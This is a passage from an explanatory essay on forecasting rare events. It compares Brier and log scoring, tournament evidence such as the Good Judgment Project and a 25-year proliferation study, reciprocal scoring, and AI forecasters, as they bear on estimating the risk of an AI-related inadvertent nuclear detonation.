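Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't, and a lower score is better. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a refinement score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the second has a score of 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05.

The logarithmic score is a common alternative. For a forecast f, it is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are again better.

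| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if not | Log score if the event happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.105 |
| 1.3% | 0.974 | 0.00017 | 4.3 | 0.013 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

If the true chance of a nuclear event is 1.3% and a forecaster says 0.1%, her expected Brier score worsens by 0.00014 and her expected log score by 0.021. If she says 60% on another question when the true chance is 70%, they worsen by 0.01 and 0.022. The two errors are about equally serious under log scoring, but under Brier scoring the nuclear error matters about 70 times less. A forecaster who wants to win a tournament scored that way therefore has little reason to spend much time on the nuclear question.

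Under log scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the results.

### The record on short questions

There is strong evidence that forecasters have real skill on questions about the near future. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project was one of five teams that IARPA supported in its 2011–2015 forecasting tournaments. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the project studied more than a million forecasts. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. These included an official control group, other research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified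 information.

*Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts on 200 questions. That figure overstates the method's skill because it includes the last days before a question resolved, when the answer was often obvious. Better evidence against luck comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), in which Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would have.

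The 2022 persuasion tournament provides weaker evidence of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

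Those rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. IARPA's organizers had avoided questions with such predictable answers. The forecast "nothing will happen" has also been right on nuclear questions every year since 1945, so a good score on them gives little evidence of skill.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Very few people have scored political forecasts over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with at least one test explosion, within five, ten and 25 years. Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of secessions and border changes.

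| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, experts | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong, non-experts | 45% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that were wrong, experts | 2% | 9% |
| Forecasts below 50% that were wrong, non-experts | 4% | 10% |

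Proliferation experts were clearly better than well-educated generalists at picking the countries that went nuclear. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they weren't just predicting proliferation everywhere. Their average Brier score worsened modestly, from 0.02 over five years to 0.05 over 25. Experts on borders had no advantage over generalists, and errors on border questions grew about 2.5 times as fast.

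This is real evidence of long-range skill, but there isn't much of it. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four proliferation experts, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 experts. They spent about a minute on each country. Three countries on the lists changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so much of the experts' advantage depends on a few cases. The researchers had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

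Nuclear proliferation leaves signs years in advance, such as reactors, a hostile neighbour or a weapons programme that inspectors have already found. The adoption of AI in a country's nuclear command is fairly similar, because it depends on budgets, technical ability and what the government fears. Experts may therefore be able to forecast adoption a decade ahead, although secrecy would make this harder. A false alarm during a crisis differs because it could result from a cloud or a software update that same morning, which nobody could foresee years ahead.

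The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat.

| Period | Experts | Implied yearly rate | Non-experts | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

These are averages, although Williams and colleagues list the 50-year figures as medians. The experts' answers fit a roughly constant risk. The non-experts' implied rate falls by more than half, either because they thought the first decade unusually dangerous or, more likely, because they didn't raise their estimates enough for longer periods.

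No nuclear war occurred in the first 25 years, so the experts have better Brier scores than the non-experts, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If a war had broken out in the first decade, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 compared with 0.73. As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a war was about 28%.

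### Below 1%

The Good Judgment Project's results give almost no support to the premise that forecasting skill carries over to tiny probabilities, because IARPA's question writers chose events that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers cite the question of whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow as an example of one too easy to use.

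The statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that tournaments on everyday events can't measure risks with fat tails, where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the superforecasting programme had never set out to measure such risks. They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody had tested how rare events must be before it disappears.

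An example in their reply helps show why the benefit shrinks. In it, a superforecaster warns of half the events that will happen and gives a false warning in 16% of the cases where nothing happens. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds of the event by about 3.1 (0.50 ÷ 0.16). An ordinary forecaster also warns of half the events but gives a false warning in 31% of the other cases, so his warning multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

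If the event normally happens half the time, the superforecaster's warning raises its probability from 50% to 76%. If it normally happens once in 1,000 cases, the same warning raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. Knowing that the risk has tripled helps only if 0.1% was the right base rate. In the 2024 survey, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of inadvertent detonation differed by a factor of 13, far more than a threefold adjustment could make up for.

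Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over to rare events by asking forecasters about many unrelated ones, such as coups, dam failures and the sudden deaths of leaders. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 such events a 0.1% chance, about one should happen if the forecasts are right, and about 13 if the true chance is 1.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on ways to improve low-probability forecasts. Good results would show that people can use small probabilities sensibly, but forecasters would still have no records for warning centres equivalent to those they can study for dam failures.

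### Errors that everyone shares

Combining forecasts does improve accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat predicting no change, but none that they beat extending the trend.

The improvement has a limit, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. Let v be the variance of one forecaster's error, r the correlation between any two forecasters' errors and n the number of forecasters. Then:

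variance of the average's error = v × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Suppose each of 41 superforecasters is typically wrong by a factor of ten, a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If their errors were uncorrelated, the geometric mean of their estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the errors, measured on the same scale, had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong by a factor of 5.2, and adding a million more forecasters would reduce that only to 5.1. A high correlation is plausible because forecasters of nuclear risk have read the same histories and lack access to the same classified information.

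The tournament's forecasts about AI are an example of a shared error. The probabilities below are the ones each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

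Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a wide margin. But the superforecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies, so general pessimism about new technology doesn't explain their error. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted an even lower cost. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

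This is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' estimates of how capable AI for nuclear command will be and how soon it will be available. Better AI could catch false alarms as well as cause them, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters overestimate or underestimate the nuclear risk. The experts on these questions also knew about AI, which many nuclear experts don't.

### Why waiting settles little

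If 2030 arrives without an inadvertent detonation, the superforecasters' 0.1% will have been a better forecast than the experts' 1.3%, but only just. The strength of the evidence is the probability of a quiet period under one estimate divided by its probability under the other:

(1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.013) = 1.012

Someone who began with even odds on which group was right should, after one period without the event, put the chance that the superforecasters are right at 50.3%. Favouring their 0.1% over the other group's 1.3% by a factor of 20, a reasonable standard for changing a policy, would take about 248 independent questions of this kind, all resolving without the event, because (0.999/0.987)^248 ≈ 20. If each question covered 5.7 years and they ran one after another, this would take about 1,400 years.

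If a detonation occurred, the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of 13, raising a 50% probability that they are right to 93%. Forecasters would learn far less if none occurred.

Forecasters can learn quickly about AI benchmarks because surprising results keep occurring. The Mathematical Olympiad result alone favoured the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, which is as much evidence as 109 nuclear questions in which no event occurred would provide.

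A decade without a failure could also be the result of a good warning. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, said that the standard of success is the harm avoided. If a forecast of 10% persuaded a government to repair a faulty warning system, and the repair prevented a failure, the forecaster would score worse than a colleague who had said 0.1%.

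### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Because the outcomes won't be known in time, researchers have looked for something else to score. One option is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The 2024 nuclear survey used a version of it. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good records into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

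Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can produce careless answers as well as careful ones. If three forecasters will win a prize for giving the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century, they could all do careful research and say 500 million, search online for a minute and say 100 million, or just say zero. In each case, none of them would gain by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues try to prevent lazy agreement by including people known for their effort and having outsiders judge written explanations. They also keep the teams anonymous so that friends can't coordinate.

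A June 2021 experiment tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people took part in three randomly assigned groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes were drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

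| Group | Error in the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control (433 people) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as paying for accuracy on the middle estimate. It did slightly worse on the full range, which also reflects how uncertain people were. Both groups did better than the control group.

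This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but only weak evidence that it would work for nuclear risk. All the questions resolved within four weeks, and none was about a rare event. More importantly, the others had to predict the answers of superforecasters who were competing for a prize based on what actually happened. In a nuclear exercise, two panels would predict each other's answers without either being scored against real outcomes, and both could settle on a familiar number like 1%.

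Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information the other team lacks, because it won't affect that team's answers. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss such information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That argument works for an untranslated newspaper article. But each person might have only a 0.1% chance of knowing about a classified report on false alarms, in which case the chance that all 50 miss it is 95%. Reciprocal scoring would then reward a former warning officer for leaving out her most valuable information.

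### Short-term indicators and conditional questions

Another approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and bear on the long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for AI with 22 people. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. For nuclear command, such a question might be whether an official report describes a false alarm caused by machine learning, or whether a state announces that it has put a neural network in its warning system.

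A forecaster's record on these indicators would show that she understands them, but not that she is right about how much they matter. Suppose she gives an inadvertent detonation a 0.1% chance. She also thinks an AI-related false alarm is 10% likely in the next two years and would triple the chance of a detonation to 0.3%. If the alarm doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to 0.078%. Her 10% forecast can be scored in two years, but her judgment that an alarm would triple the risk can't, and the final estimate depends on both.

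The 2022 tournament is the best test so far of whether short-term accuracy identifies the right long-term view. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so more accurate participants weren't consistently more or less worried. The test used only 38 questions, most of them not about nuclear weapons, and the result may change when the next group resolves in 2030. For now, a government couldn't get a better estimate of nuclear risk by picking the tournament's most accurate participants.

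Conditional questions have a similar weakness. They can be scored only if the condition occurs, and even then the answers mix what the event causes with what it reveals. Karger and colleagues avoid this mixing by telling forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. This makes the question much more useful, but its answer can never be checked, so they use reciprocal scoring again. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters used this method to estimate the effects of American COVID-19 policies. The teams largely agreed, which is encouraging, but they were also paid for agreeing.

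Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that these methods would be worth having even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. This is a reasonable defence for nuclear command, because a government could revise a five-year estimate every year and doesn't have to decide today how its warning systems will work in 2045.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

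Some critics think such estimates do more harm than good. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who studies nuclear history, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that some nuclear crises ended safely despite failures of control, and that officials and scholars became overconfident because they treated these outcomes as proof of good management. A forecaster who bases a numerical estimate on 80 years without nuclear war may be making the same mistake.

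The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue more generally in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that probabilities suit problems like dice and life insurance, where the possible outcomes are known and the past is a fair guide. They see little meaning in a probability for a one-off event whose possible causes nobody can list. An AI-related failure in nuclear command fits that description well. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that forecasters would need many cases of nuclear use and near misses to calibrate themselves, and that these don't exist.

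The usual reply is that vague words are worse than numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the officer responsible, General Gray, later believed his wording had contributed to the blunder. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

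*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, used nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to show that rounding makes forecasts less accurate. The difference between 60% and 65% is therefore meaningful, at least for skilled forecasters. The study doesn't show the same for 0.1% and 0.05%, because few of the project's questions were about events that unlikely.

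Critics who refuse to give probabilities also have to decide which dangers to spend money on. Saying that the world was lucky in 1962 implies that a worse outcome was fairly likely, which is a rough probability. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make a version of this argument against Taleb. If every frightening story justifies precautions, anyone who can invent one can block any technology. Ruling out the silliest stories requires judging how probable they are.

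How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose a new check in a warning centre costs $100 million and would halve the chance of an inadvertent detonation before 2030, and a government values avoiding the detonation at $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $6.5 billion if the chance is 1.3% and $500 million if it is 0.1%, so the check is worth buying on either group's estimate. At 0.01%, the benefit would be only $50 million, less than the cost. Kay and King's objection is therefore much stronger against a forecaster who claims to know that the risk is 0.01% than against an official who only needs to know whether it is above 0.02%, the level at which the check breaks even.

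### AI forecasters

AI systems have become strong forecasters of near-term events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) described them as approaching the level of superforecasters, and the Harvard Kennedy School discussion considered what policymakers should do if AI soon outperforms the best humans. Much of the improvement comes from better models, and some from the software around them. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good surrounding software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. In an autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winning systems combined several forecasts.

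The evidence is again mostly about questions with short deadlines. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI and human forecasters, uses questions from public forecasting sites and others generated from datasets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of these questions have resolved, mainly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding limits to AI forecasts, but its point about deadlines is fair.

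Rare events are hard for AI systems to forecast too. Developers can train a model to forecast elections by rewarding it when its answers prove accurate. There are no mistaken nuclear launches to train on, so a model's estimate would depend on the same histories and expert opinions that people use. Running the model 10,000 times wouldn't help much, because the runs would share most of their errors. Testing it on past decades is also difficult, because training data that covers the 1990s would show that no nuclear war took place.

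Some developers also keep their systems' forecasts within set upper and lower limits. This avoids very bad scores when something unlikely happens, but a floor of 1% would hide differences between risks below 1%, as Metaculus's scale did in 2022.

The main advantage of AI systems is the number of forecasts they can make. People get tired after a few dozen questions, whereas an AI system could answer 10,000 questions about unlikely events in a day. If it gave each event a 0.1% chance and about ten happened, that would be much better evidence of skill at forecasting events with probabilities below 1% than any human forecaster has produced. Researchers would still have to guess whether the skill extended to nuclear command, because a system trained on public records of coups and dam failures would have no more information than they do about what happens inside a Russian or Chinese warning centre.
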